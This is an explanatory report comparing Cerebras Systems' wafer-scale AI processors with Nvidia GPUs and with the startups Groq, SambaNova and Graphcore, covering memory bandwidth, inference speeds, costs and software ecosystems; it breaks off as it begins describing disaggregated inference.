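# Cerebras Systems as a challenger to Nvidia in AI chips

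## Nvidia, Cerebras and the other AI chip startups

Cerebras Systems, a chip company in Sunnyvale, California, makes the largest processor on the market, a square of silicon about as wide as a dinner plate. It sells the processor inside its own computers and rents out time on those computers over the internet, mostly to customers who want AI models to answer quickly. Its main competitor, Nvidia, supplies most of the chips that run AI today. The two companies announced a multiyear partnership on 1 December 2026.

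Cerebras, Groq and Graphcore started in 2016 and SambaNova in 2017, each with a plan for a chip that would handle AI better than Nvidia's. Each plan included a bet about memory, and understanding those bets requires some knowledge of how a language model runs.

### What a language model needs from a chip

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with a piece of text. During training, the model makes predictions over a great deal of text, and software repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer people's questions, with the weights fixed. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one.

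Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt. The chip can process the prompt's tokens in parallel, so its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every new token, the chip has to fetch weights from memory again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The chip does little arithmetic on each byte it fetches, so its circuits spend much of decode waiting for data. SambaNova analysed six set-ups and found that decode took between 75 and 97 percent of inference time, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SambaNova and Supermicro Split Inference in Two* (2026). SambaNova sells chips for decode, so it has an interest in that figure, but the reason for the imbalance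 is not in dispute.

Nvidia's main product is the GPU (graphics processing unit), which performs huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but the same parallelism suits AI training and inference. A data center GPU keeps the model's weights in high bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. HBM holds a lot of data, but that data still has to travel between the memory chips and the processor.

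SRAM is memory inside the processor, next to the circuits that calculate. It is much faster than HBM but takes up far more silicon per byte, so a chip of ordinary size has room for only a few hundred megabytes. The SRAM on a Groq 3 chip delivers 150 terabytes per second, compared with 22 for the memory of Nvidia's Rubin GPU, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*.

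### A chip the size of a wafer

Factories make processors on round silicon wafers 30 centimetres across, then saw each wafer into dozens of chips. Cerebras leaves the wafer whole, apart from trimming the edges. Its current processor, the WSE-3, is a square 21.5 centimetres on a side, with an area of 46,225 square millimetres according to the prospectus for its share sale (Cerebras, 2026). It has 900,000 cores (small, separate calculating units) and 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. Nvidia's B200 GPU has about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon across two pieces, called dies.

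In the same prospectus, the founders argue that AI is limited by communication. Data moves thousands of times faster within a chip than between chips, so a model spread over many small chips loses time and power whenever data moves between them. One very large chip avoids most of these transfers and has room for far more SRAM than a small one.

Other companies had tried to sell wafer-sized chips, most famously Trilogy Systems in the 1980s, and all had failed. Part of the difficulty is wiring, because the machines that print circuits expose a wafer one rectangle at a time and leave a blank strip between neighbouring rectangles for the saw. Working with its manufacturer, TSMC, Cerebras found a way to lay wires across those strips, so the 84 dies on the wafer form one continuous grid in which each core passes data to its neighbours.

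Manufacturing defects were the other big obstacle. Every wafer has some microscopic defects at random locations, and a single badly placed one can ruin an ordinary chip. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an average of one defect per ten square centimetres. A GPU die of eight square centimetres would then have 0.8 defects on average and an e^−0.8, or about 45 percent, chance of having none, which is acceptable to a manufacturer. The WSE-3 covers 462 square centimetres and would have about 46 defects on average. The chance of making one without defects would be e^−46, or roughly one in 10^20, so Cerebras would almost certainly never produce one.

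Cerebras therefore designed a chip that works despite its defects. The cores are tiny, about 0.05 square millimetres each, so a defect usually disables only one core and wastes very little silicon. Cerebras prints around 970,000 cores and needs only 900,000. After testing a wafer, it sets the links between cores to route around the dead ones, which leaves the software with an unbroken grid. In the example above, 46 defects would destroy perhaps two or three square millimetres out of 46,225. Nvidia also switches off faulty blocks on its GPUs, but those blocks are many times larger, so each defect wastes more silicon.

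A working wafer still needs power and cooling. The silicon and the circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, and the difference is enough to crack a chip this wide. Coolant also heats up before it reaches the far side of the chip. Cerebras had to design its own packaging, power delivery and water cooling, which is one reason it sells the WSE-3 inside a complete computer, the CS-3.

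### From first systems to the stock market

Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020 and a second generation in 2022. A few supercomputing centers and life science companies bought them. The founders concede in the prospectus that "the market wasn't ready" and that the machines "struggled to find a home". At the time, the company mainly sold computers for training. In August 2024 it opened a cloud service for inference, where customers could pay by the token without buying hardware.

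Cerebras filed to go public in September 2024. The US committee that screens foreign investment was then reviewing a stake held by G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group and Cerebras's largest customer. The committee cleared the stake in March 2025. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026) reports that Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025 without ever setting terms for the offering. Sacra's *OpenAI's side chip* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to regulatory scrutiny and concern about Cerebras's reliance on G42 for revenue. The committee's review had ended half a year earlier, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

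Cerebras's second attempt to go public went much better. It filed publicly in April 2026, after a year in which its revenue grew from $290 million to $510 million, by Sacra's estimate. Renaissance Capital guessed the IPO might raise $2 billion. In May Cerebras offered 30 million shares at $185 each, worth $5.55 billion, or $6.4 billion including the extra shares the underwriters had an option to buy. Cerebras calls it the largest semiconductor IPO ever.

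Cerebras is still very small next to Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue is about 500 times Cerebras's core revenue. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) puts the data center share at about 93 percent. Cerebras's core revenue for its own third quarter was $230.9 million, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Core revenue is the company's adjusted measure, which excludes data center costs that it passes on to customers and adds back the cost of warrants (rights to buy its shares) that it has given them.

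The revenue gap is also widening. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Cerebras's revenue under standard accounting rules rose 55 percent in a year to $210.8 million. Nvidia's grew by 103 percent. By revenue, Nvidia was about 420 times as large as Cerebras in the autumn of 2025 and about 550 times as large a year later. The comparison is a little unfair to Cerebras because Nvidia's total includes training systems and networking equipment, but Nvidia would still be far larger after adjusting for that.

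### Groq, SambaNova and Graphcore

The other three startups worked with chips of ordinary size, so each had to decide what to do about the shortage of SRAM.

| Chip | SRAM per chip | HBM per chip | Position of the company, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | none | listed on the Nasdaq |
| Groq 3 LPU | 500 MB | none | independent in name; Nvidia has its technology and leaders |
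| SambaNova SN40L | 520 MB | 64 GB | private, with Intel as a shareholder |
| Graphcore GC200 | 900 MB | none | owned by SoftBank |

Groq's approach is the closest to Cerebras's. Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), keeps the weights in SRAM and uses no HBM. One LPU holds only a small fraction of a large model, so Groq links hundreds of them, and its software schedules each data movement in advance. Groq sold access to these machines through a cloud service, GroqCloud. Investors valued the company at close to $7 billion in 2025.

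Bloomberg's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025) reports that under a deal announced on 24 December 2025, Nvidia would pay to use Groq's technology in future products. Some of Groq's executives would move to Nvidia, and Groq would remain independent under a new chief executive. The often-repeated price of $20 billion has limited support. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Groq deal* (2025) traces it to a CNBC report whose main source was Alex Davis, one of Groq's investors.

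Nvidia's annual report gives a lower figure of $17.0 billion, with $13.0 billion paid at closing and another $4.0 billion due within a year, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Nvidia booked $2.5 billion of this as technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can identify. Under US accounting rules, a company records goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia treated the agreement as an acquisition in its accounts even though its legal form is a non-exclusive licence.

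Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thought antitrust law was the main risk to Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq, and that the licence structure might "keep the fiction of competition alive" (quoted in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement*, 2025). US senators Warren and Blumenthal also wrote to Nvidia about the deal.

Within three months, at its March 2026 conference, Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of LPUs that works alongside its new Vera Rubin GPUs and is due in the second half of the year, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026). The rack holds 256 LPUs with 500 megabytes of SRAM each, by Nvidia's specifications. The total, 128 gigabytes, is slightly less than three Cerebras wafers hold. Each LPU has about one twenty-fifth of a Rubin GPU's arithmetic power, so it would be a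 poor choice for prefill, and Nvidia uses it to speed up decode.

The LPX also seems to have pushed aside one of Nvidia's own designs. ServeTheHome noticed that Rubin CPX, an inference chip Nvidia had unveiled only the previous September, was missing from the conference. When reporters asked about it, Nvidia representatives said the company was now focusing on the LPUs. This is good evidence that the startups were right about decode, since the largest GPU maker in the world paid $17 billion for a chip that keeps its weights in SRAM.

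SambaNova took a middle course with its chip, the RDU, which has three tiers of memory: a little SRAM, a larger amount of HBM, and ordinary memory chips behind that. A single rack of 16 chips can hold very large models, or several models at once, where Groq would need many racks. But this design depends on HBM, which is in short supply, as Dong Jing (董静) noted in *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿* for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. SambaNova sells racks for customers to run in their own buildings and also offers a cloud service.

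SambaNova, valued at $5.1 billion in 2021, began exploring a sale in late 2025 after struggling to raise money, according to CRN's *Intel Looking To Acquire Startup AI Chip Developer SambaNova*. Intel, whose chief executive Lip-Bu Tan also chairs SambaNova, offered $1.6 billion including debt, about a third of the 2021 valuation, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The talks had stalled by January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* (2026).

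Funding then recovered. In February SambaNova raised more than $350 million from investors including Intel and introduced a new chip, the SN50, with the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank Corp. as its first customer. In July SambaNova closed the first $1 billion of another round at a valuation of $11 billion and named JPMorganChase as a customer. Dina (2026) noted in *SambaNova raises fresh funding at an $11bn valuation* that this was roughly five times the company's value a few months earlier.

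SambaNova has also stopped presenting itself as a replacement for Nvidia. In November 2026 it announced that the server maker Supermicro would build SN50 racks to run next to Nvidia GPUs, with the GPUs doing prefill and the SN50s doing decode. The plan covers 10,000 chips at first, but Nexithon Technologies found no price, purchase commitment or shipping date for them. SambaNova has a smaller but firmer order from the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which is tripling its SambaNova installation with the help of a $5 million federal grant.

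Graphcore, from Bristol in England, fared worst of the four. Its processor, the IPU, carried 900 megabytes of SRAM, a great deal for a chip of normal size in 2020, and used no HBM. Data that did not fit went into much slower ordinary memory outside the chip. Graphcore sold IPUs in servers, chiefly to research groups and cloud companies, and in late 2020 investors valued it at about $2.8 billion. But sales stayed small, and its accounts for 2022 showed revenue of $2.7 million and a loss of more than $200 million. SoftBank Group bought the company in July 2024 for an undisclosed sum, which press reports put at around $600 million, less than Graphcore had raised from investors. SoftBank Corp., part of the same group, still became the first customer for another company's chip, the SN50.

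Graphcore's history suggests that Cerebras's rise depended on timing as well as memory. Both companies built chips with large amounts of SRAM, and both struggled to find customers before ChatGPT. A Cerebras wafer holds almost fifty times as much SRAM as a Graphcore IPU, which matters a good deal for today's models, but that advantage did little for Cerebras in 2022, when its revenue was about $25 million. Orders from G42 carried it through the next two years, and it opened its inference service shortly before demand took off for the fast answers its memory made possible. Graphcore, which had run out of money, had been sold the previous month. SambaNova's recovery also suggests that timing mattered, since its value multiplied in 2026 with a design that relies heavily on HBM.

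## Memory bandwidth, measured speed and what the speed costs

Because a chip has to reread the weights for every token during decode, its memory bandwidth, the amount of data per second that it can read from memory, puts a ceiling on how fast one user's answer can appear:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The bytes read per token are the weights the model uses for that token plus the user's KV cache. Some models use all their weights for every token. Mixture-of-experts models use only a small share, so only that share counts toward the bytes read.

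Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, generating each token for one user requires reading 140 gigabytes. An Nvidia B200 package reads 8 terabytes per second, so it can generate at most 8,000 ÷ 140, or about 57, tokens per second for that user. Eight packages can each hold an eighth of every layer and read their shares simultaneously, which raises the ceiling to about 457. The WSE-3 reads 21 petabytes (21,000 terabytes) per second, for a ceiling of 150,000 tokens per second.

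A 140-gigabyte model does not fit in the WSE-3's 44 gigabytes, so Cerebras has to spread it over at least four wafers. Each wafer holds a consecutive group of layers, and every token passes through the wafers in turn. The extra wafers add memory, but they don't raise the maximum speed at which the system can generate a single answer.

Speculative decoding is one common way past the ceiling. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. If it keeps three tokens per pass on average, the ceiling triples. The method works on both GPUs and wafers.

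### Why 2,625 times the bandwidth gives 15 times the speed

In its prospectus, Cerebras claims that its chip has 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of a B200 package and that its service answers up to 15 times faster than GPU services. The speed claim is based on Llama 3.3 70B, which Cerebras measured at 2,457 tokens per second on its own service in April 2026, with prompts of 10,000 tokens. It compared this result with figures for four large clouds from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI services. Those clouds ranged from 62 to 164 tokens per second.

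GPUs work in groups, which narrows the bandwidth gap. The wafer has 328 times the memory bandwidth of eight B200s. If the fastest GPU cloud used eight B200s and 16-bit weights, it reached 36 percent of the maximum speed its memory bandwidth allows, compared with 1.6 percent for Cerebras.

At 2,457 tokens per second, each token takes about 407 microseconds. Reading 140 gigabytes at the WSE-3's full bandwidth takes less than 7 microseconds. *Cerebras*, an analysis by Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the wafer's peak rate as 15.6 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second). At that rate, the arithmetic takes about 9 microseconds more. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops, which assumes the wafer can skip seven of every eight calculations. Sending data from one CS-3 to the next takes 5 microseconds, or 20 for a full trip around four wafers. That leaves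 about 370 of the 407 microseconds unaccounted for.

Most of that time probably goes to coordination inside the wafer. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each must finish before the next can start, which leaves about 5 microseconds per layer. In that time, many small cores have to receive their inputs, multiply them, combine partial results with cores elsewhere on the wafer and wait for the slowest core to finish. Faster memory does little to speed up these steps. Commercial services also share machines among users, which adds some waiting. If Cerebras used speculative decoding in the test, a full pass through the model took longer than 407 microseconds.

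Larger models need more wafers and so spend more time transferring data between them. Forty transfers at 5 microseconds each would add 200 microseconds per token, which would cap a single answer at 5,000 tokens per second even if computation took no time. According to Xie and colleagues, each WSE-3 can also exchange only 150 gigabytes per second with other hardware, a sixth of what one Blackwell GPU exchanges with its neighbours. These limits prevent Cerebras from splitting individual layers across wafers the way GPU owners split them across GPUs.

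### Speeds on commercial services

Llama 3.3 70B shows Cerebras at its best, because the hardware has to read all 70 billion of the model's weights for each token. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, is a mixture of experts that uses only about 5 billion of its weights for each token. According to the prospectus, Cerebras runs that model at 1,735 tokens per second, compared with 458 for the fastest of four large clouds.

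Smaller companies that specialise in fast inference offer higher speeds than the large clouds. Around the same time, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* recorded 681 tokens per second for one such company, Eigen AI, 615 for another, Fireworks, and 1,652 for Cerebras. Cerebras's result is within 5 percent of its own measurement, so the company seems to have tested itself fairly. But it was 2.4 times as fast as the fastest GPU service, a much smaller lead than the headline number.

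Cerebras regains some of its lead on very large models. In May 2026 it began serving Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights from the Chinese lab Moonshot, to business customers. Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second, 6.7 times the speed of the fastest GPU cloud and 23 times the median, according to VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026). In August, Cerebras (2026) reported 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, then one of OpenAI's frontier models. That is consistent with Xie and colleagues' forecast in May that OpenAI's largest models would run at less than 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras.

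| Model | Date (2026) | Cerebras, tokens per second | Fastest GPU service in the comparison | Ratio | Who measured Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | April | 2,457 | 164 (large clouds only) | 15 | Cerebras |
| GPT-OSS-120B | April | 1,735 | 458 (large clouds only) | 3.8 | Cerebras |
| GPT-OSS-120B | around April | 1,652 | 681 | 2.4 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K2.6 | May | 981 | about 146 | 6.7 | Artificial Analysis |
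| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | 750 | none given | – | Cerebras |

Measured speed also depends a good deal on test conditions. When GPT-OSS-120B came out in August 2025, Cerebras announced a record of 3,000 tokens per second, far above any speed in the table for the same model.

In August 2026 Cerebras (2026) introduced the CS-4, which runs essentially the same wafer at twice the clock speed and so doubles its memory bandwidth. The company says it generates more than 4,400 tokens per second on GPT-OSS-120B, "up to 30 times faster than GPU solutions". The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* pointed out that the claim rests on one model and on unnamed GPU systems. A 30-fold lead implies that the GPU service used for comparison ran at about 150 tokens per second. Compared with Eigen AI's 681 tokens per second, the CS-4 would be about 6.5 times as fast.

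Artificial Analysis now also times whole tasks, including the wait before the answer starts. In its latest results, *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, Cerebras finished an average task in 0.9 minutes, compared with 3.0 for SambaNova, 3.7 for Groq and 3.8 for Microsoft Azure, the fastest of the other clouds. Cerebras reached 92 percent of the reference version's accuracy and Azure reached 97 percent, so a little of Cerebras's speed may come from reduced quality.

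### Serving many users with each read

The ceiling applies to one user's answer. A GPU can read a weight once and apply it to the next token of many users' answers, a technique called batching. Only the KV caches are private to each user, so the formula becomes:

tokens per second for each user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (weights + number of users × KV cache)

Eight B200s running Llama 3.3 70B can generate at most 447 tokens per second for a single user with 10,000 tokens of text so far, or about 3.3 gigabytes of KV cache. With 32 such users, the maximum speed for each falls 42 percent to 261 tokens per second, while the maximum total output rises almost nineteenfold to about 8,400.

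This works because a GPU has spare arithmetic capacity. Xie and colleagues calculate that recent GPUs can perform over a thousand calculations for each byte they read, while decode for one user needs only a few. The WSE-3 can perform only 0.74 calculations per byte. A single user's decode can, in theory, occupy all of its arithmetic capacity, so adding users increases total output much less than on a GPU. The whole wafer delivers 15.6 petaflops, about as much as one Nvidia GB300 GPU. That comparison favours Nvidia because it compares 16-bit calculations on the wafer with simpler 4-bit ones on the GPU, but most commercial inference is moving to 4 bits.

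In SemiAnalysis' own GPU tests, reported in *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b*, one B200 processed 44,489 tokens per second while giving each user 50 per second, at a cost of 1.1 cents per million tokens. The prompts were about eight times as long as the answers, and the total probably includes them. If so, the GPU would still be writing about 4,900 tokens per second for about 100 people. For work that nobody is waiting for, such as summarising an archive overnight, producing many answers at once is a much better use of hardware than producing a single answer very fast.

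### Forty-four gigabytes per wafer

Batching also takes memory, and each wafer has only 44 gigabytes. For each token of text, Llama 3.3 70B stores two sets of 1,024 numbers in each of its 80 layers. At two bytes per number, that makes 328 kilobytes per token, so a 100,000-token context needs about 33 gigabytes. The model's weights take up 140 of the 176 gigabytes on four wafers, which leaves 36 gigabytes, enough for one user with a context of that length.

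That number is awkward because a row of four wafers needs tokens from at least four users in progress at once to keep every wafer busy. Cerebras can add wafers or move caches to a companion server with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory. But at 150 gigabytes per second for each wafer, returning one 33-gigabyte cache to four wafers takes about 55 milliseconds, during which the system could generate more than 130 tokens.

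A single Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, and a rack of 72 has about 20 terabytes. Xie and colleagues estimate that a customer could buy five such racks for the price of 24 CS-3s, which together have about one terabyte.

Long contexts are now common in the work Cerebras most wants. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from AI coding tools and found a median length of 96,300 tokens. Almost half were longer than 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras's public service accepted. The volunteers who supplied the requests may be unusually heavy users, but coding agents do tend to carry long histories. The public service also offers few models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Cerebras* listed only GPT-OSS-120B, in two settings.

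Newer models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, ease the problem by compressing the KV cache. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) estimated in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that running DeepSeek V4 Pro with a million-token context would still take at least about 20 Cerebras systems, or about 40 to handle 256 requests at a time. The 40 systems would cost over $20 million and draw a megawatt. Xie, Shan and Chu also expected OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras to 256,000 tokens of context, a quarter of its maximum, to save memory. Cerebras can serve frontier models, but it needs many wafers and has a strong reason to keep contexts short.

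### Memory cells that have stopped shrinking

Chip designers can no longer count on each new manufacturing process to fit much more memory into the same area, as they could for decades. Cerebras's first wafer, made on TSMC's 16-nanometre process, had 18 gigabytes of SRAM. The second, at 7 nanometres, had 40, and the third, at 5 nanometres, has 44. Between the second and third, the number of logic transistors grew by about half, while memory grew by a tenth.

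Xie and colleagues expect this to get worse. SRAM cells are no smaller in the most common version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process than in its 5-nanometre process, and they expect little improvement in later generations. SRAM already fills half of the wafer. A GPU maker can place more HBM next to its chip, but Cerebras already uses the whole wafer, so any extra memory has to displace cores. The CS-4 has the same 44 gigabytes per wafer as the CS-3.

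Cerebras says in its prospectus that it intends to keep expanding on-chip memory. One concept it has shown places a second wafer of denser memory on top of the first. Xie and colleagues doubt the timetable, because two whole wafers would have to stay bonded while one of them gives off more than 20 kilowatts of heat. Nvidia plans to stack extra SRAM on a future Groq chip, which should be easier because a chip is much smaller than a wafer.

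### Price, power and Cerebras's replies

Cerebras was the most expensive of the 15 services in Artificial Analysis's latest results for GPT-OSS-120B, at $0.76 per task. CoreWeave, the cheapest, charged about $0.07 but took 11 minutes. Crusoe was perhaps the best compromise, charging $0.12 and taking 4.9 minutes.

Cerebras has answered complaints about its prices by pointing to speed per dollar. When it began offering GPT-OSS-120B, it claimed 16 times the speed of the median GPU cloud for less than twice the cost, or 8.4 times as many tokens per second for each dollar. That advantage has since narrowed, although the comparison is rough because the two tests measure speed differently. In the latest results, the 12 other services, excluding Groq and SambaNova because they use their own chips, have a median time of about 7 minutes and a median cost of about 22 cents. Cerebras is roughly eight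 times faster for 3.4 times the price, or about 2.3 times the speed per dollar. The measure also treats doubling the speed as worth exactly as much as halving the price, which is true for some customers but not for others.

Cerebras's broader reply is that it can charge more because "fast tokens are more valuable than slow tokens" (Cerebras, 2026). Some evidence supports this. Anthropic introduced a fast mode for its Claude Opus 4.6 model at six times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed, and Xie and colleagues report that it accounted for 80 percent of SemiAnalysis's AI spending in April 2026. Many of the firm's engineers declined a newer, more capable model because it had no fast mode. One company of enthusiasts is a small sample, but they paid the premium despite knowing the price of hardware better than most.

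Cerebras needs that premium because its machines are expensive to build. Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and its companion server cost $450,000. The wafer accounts for only about $20,000 of this before extra processing. Much of the rest pays for custom power delivery, cooling and the special masks that Cerebras uses to wire around defects. Xie and colleagues think a wafer in the CS-4 may cost about the same as one in the CS-3. If it does, and speed doubles as promised, the hardware cost of each token would roughly halve.

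It is less clear whether Cerebras's systems are more energy-efficient. Keeping data on one wafer does save energy, as Cerebras says. But a CS-3's wafer draws about 25 kilowatts and needs coolant at around 21°C, so Cerebras's Oklahoma City data center has a large chiller plant. Nvidia's comparable racks accept water at up to 45°C, which outside air can cool for much of the year. A CS-4 rack draws an estimated 120 to 140 kilowatts, about half as much as comparable AMD and Nvidia racks, according to The Next Web. That difference is weak evidence of efficiency, because the racks can serve different numbers of users.

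Cerebras claims that the CS-4 delivers up to ten times the throughput per watt of the CS-3, based on internal benchmarks and projections. Xie and colleagues see at best a slight gain in performance per watt, since the new wafer does about twice the work on about twice the power. Some of the difference may come from disaggregated inference, in which other machines handle prefill and the wafers handle only decode. Cerebras says this raises throughput by up to five times in its work with AMD. *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the partnership with Nvidia divides the work the same way, with GB300 racks for prefill and CS-3s for decode.

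## Software, and systems shared with GPUs

Cerebras's own engineers prepared the models that run on its cloud service. A customer who wants to run a different model on a CS-3 needs software that can turn it into instructions for 900,000 cores. Cerebras started far behind Nvidia in this kind of software. Nvidia released CUDA, its programming platform for GPUs, in 2007, well before Cerebras existed.

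### What CUDA gives Nvidia

Few AI researchers write CUDA code themselves. Most write their models in PyTorch, a free framework, as a series of operations such as matrix multiplications. PyTorch passes each operation to a kernel, a small program that carries it out on the chip. For almost two decades, Nvidia and many outside developers have tuned kernels for its GPUs. They have also built libraries such as cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic, tools for finding slow or faulty code, and free programs such as vLLM, which serves a model to many users at once.

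All this makes it easy to try new ideas on a GPU. A researcher who invents a new kind of layer can usually run it straight away by combining existing kernels, and somebody can write a faster kernel later if the layer becomes popular. This is harder on other chips. Engineers who served large models on Huawei's Ascend chips often had to run the models in a slow mode because the fast mode was missing or came with warnings that it might be unstable, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026).

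*Why Cerebras' Mind-Boggling LLM Raw Speed Is Still Falling Into Nvidia's Massive...* (Sirois, 2026) makes a similar complaint, that the major frameworks work well on Nvidia hardware from the start, while Cerebras needs special compilation and engineering help for anything unusual. Sirois writes for investors and gives no examples, but academic users of the wafer describe much the same problems.

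Model designs also suit GPUs better. Meta's Llama models have narrow layers, which limit the data that GPUs must exchange but are hard to spread over the hundreds of thousands of cores on a Cerebras chip. Cerebras says in its prospectus that it and OpenAI will design future models and Cerebras hardware together, which may ease this problem.

### From a PyTorch model to the wafer

Developers write models for the CS-3 in CSTorch, Cerebras's version of PyTorch. The compiler then turns the model into a graph of its layers. *DABench-LLM* (2026) reports that on the older CS-2, the compiler next makes a kernel for each layer, gives each kernel a share of the cores, and loads the whole model onto the wafer at once. Similar layers get similar shares, because the layers work like stations on an assembly line, where the slowest station limits the speed of the whole line.

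A GPU runs its kernels one after another, so a programmer can change one without changing the others. On the Cerebras wafer, kernels sit side by side and share limited space, so a change to one layer can alter the whole layout. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI chips, found that language models took longer to build for Cerebras than for SambaNova, and longer still for Groq. The researchers also couldn't benchmark single operations on the Cerebras system, which makes it harder to tell why a model runs slowly.

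Larger models have to be divided among wafers as well. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) uses the example of Kimi K3, an open model with about 3 trillion weights in 93 layers. At 4 bits per weight, each layer averages about 16 gigabytes. A wafer has room for two such layers and about 12 gigabytes of other data, so the model needs roughly 47 wafers if each layer stays on one wafer. Cerebras also needs kernels for linear attention, a newer technique used in 69 of the layers.

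Once the model is in place, serving software receives users' requests and returns answers. A management layer above it sends each request to a group of machines that holds a copy of the model, and it checks that the copies are working.

Programmers can also bypass PyTorch and write kernels in CSL, Cerebras's own low-level language. They must then decide which code runs on which cores and plan the routes between them. Each core has 48 kilobytes of memory for both code and data, and its router has 24 message channels, according to *SpaDA* (2025). Scientists have shown interest in using the wafer for simulations, but *An MLIR Lowering Pipeline for Stencils at Wafer-Scale* (2026) reports that very few do, mainly because moving existing code takes so much effort. It presents a compiler that automates this conversion for one common family of simulations.

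### Who can do without CUDA

Customers who buy tokens through Cerebras's cloud can ignore CUDA. The service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so a developer can switch by changing little more than the web address, access key and model name. But these customers can use only the models Cerebras offers, and in November the public service had just one.

Customers who buy a CS-3 get more choice but also have more work to do. Cerebras publishes ready-made code for over 30 kinds of AI workload, though *The xPU-athalon* notes that the company's open-source tools are mainly for training. A buyer who wants to serve a new model may therefore have to wait for Cerebras to support it.

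Labs that are inventing new architectures depend on Cerebras most. Sparse models, in which many weights are zero, are an example. Cerebras advertises the wafer's ability to skip zeros, but its PyTorch interface still stores them, along with a map of where they are, which wastes the chip's limited memory. *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026) gets around this with custom kernels written in CSL, Cerebras's programming language. A lab with good engineers can do the same, but they would have to work in a language that far fewer people know than CUDA.

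### The same wafer with three kinds of software

In *WaferLLM* (2025), He, Huang and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research measured how much the software matters. They used a WSE-2, the generation before Cerebras's current wafer, to run Llama 3 8B, a small model, with prompts and answers of 4,096 tokens each.

The team first adapted two existing compilers to the wafer. Ladder is for chips such as GPUs, whose cores share one memory, and T10 is for Graphcore's IPU. The team then wrote its own system, WaferLLM, in about 7,000 lines of CSL and 2,000 lines of Python. For comparison, the team ran the model with vLLM on an Nvidia A100, a GPU from the same 7-nanometre generation.

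| Hardware | Software | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| WSE-2 | Ladder | 8.7 |
| A100 | vLLM | 78 |
| WSE-2 | T10 | 95 |
| WSE-2 | WaferLLM | 2,480 |

A wafer with thousands of times the A100's memory bandwidth was nine times slower than the A100 when running software designed for GPUs, but 32 times faster when running software designed for the wafer.

The team adapted Ladder and T10 itself, and people more familiar with those compilers might have got better results from them. The wafer also has more than 50 times as much silicon as an A100, so a 32-fold lead over one GPU is weak evidence about value for money.

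But better adaptation would not remove the underlying problem. A core can take up to a thousand times longer to reach memory on the far side of the wafer than to reach its own, and GPU software does not account for this difference. GPU software also adds each new token's data to the end of the KV cache. On the wafer, that data keeps landing on the same few cores, which fill up while others still have space. Llama 3 8B ran out of room after 382 tokens this way. He and colleagues raised the limit to 137,548 tokens by passing older data to neighbouring cores as new data arrived.

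Their routine for multiplying a matrix by a vector, the main operation in decode, also ran up to 4.6 times as fast as the one Cerebras supplied. A small university team would be unlikely to beat Nvidia's cuBLAS by that much. Cerebras has probably improved its software since, but in early 2025 that software clearly could have been much faster.

The wafer was much less impressive at prefill, which mostly multiplies matrices by other matrices. It did this kind of multiplication about eight times as fast as the A100 but used more than three times as much energy for the same work. On matrix-vector multiplication, it was up to 606 times as fast and 22 times as energy-efficient. The WSE-3 is more efficient than the WSE-2, and newer GPUs are more efficient than the A100. The wafer's uneven performance on the two kinds of multiplication is a good reason to run prefill on another machine.

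### Reading on one machine and writing on another

Disaggregated inference does exactly that. In the system that Nvidia and Cerebras announced in December 2026, a request goes through four steps:

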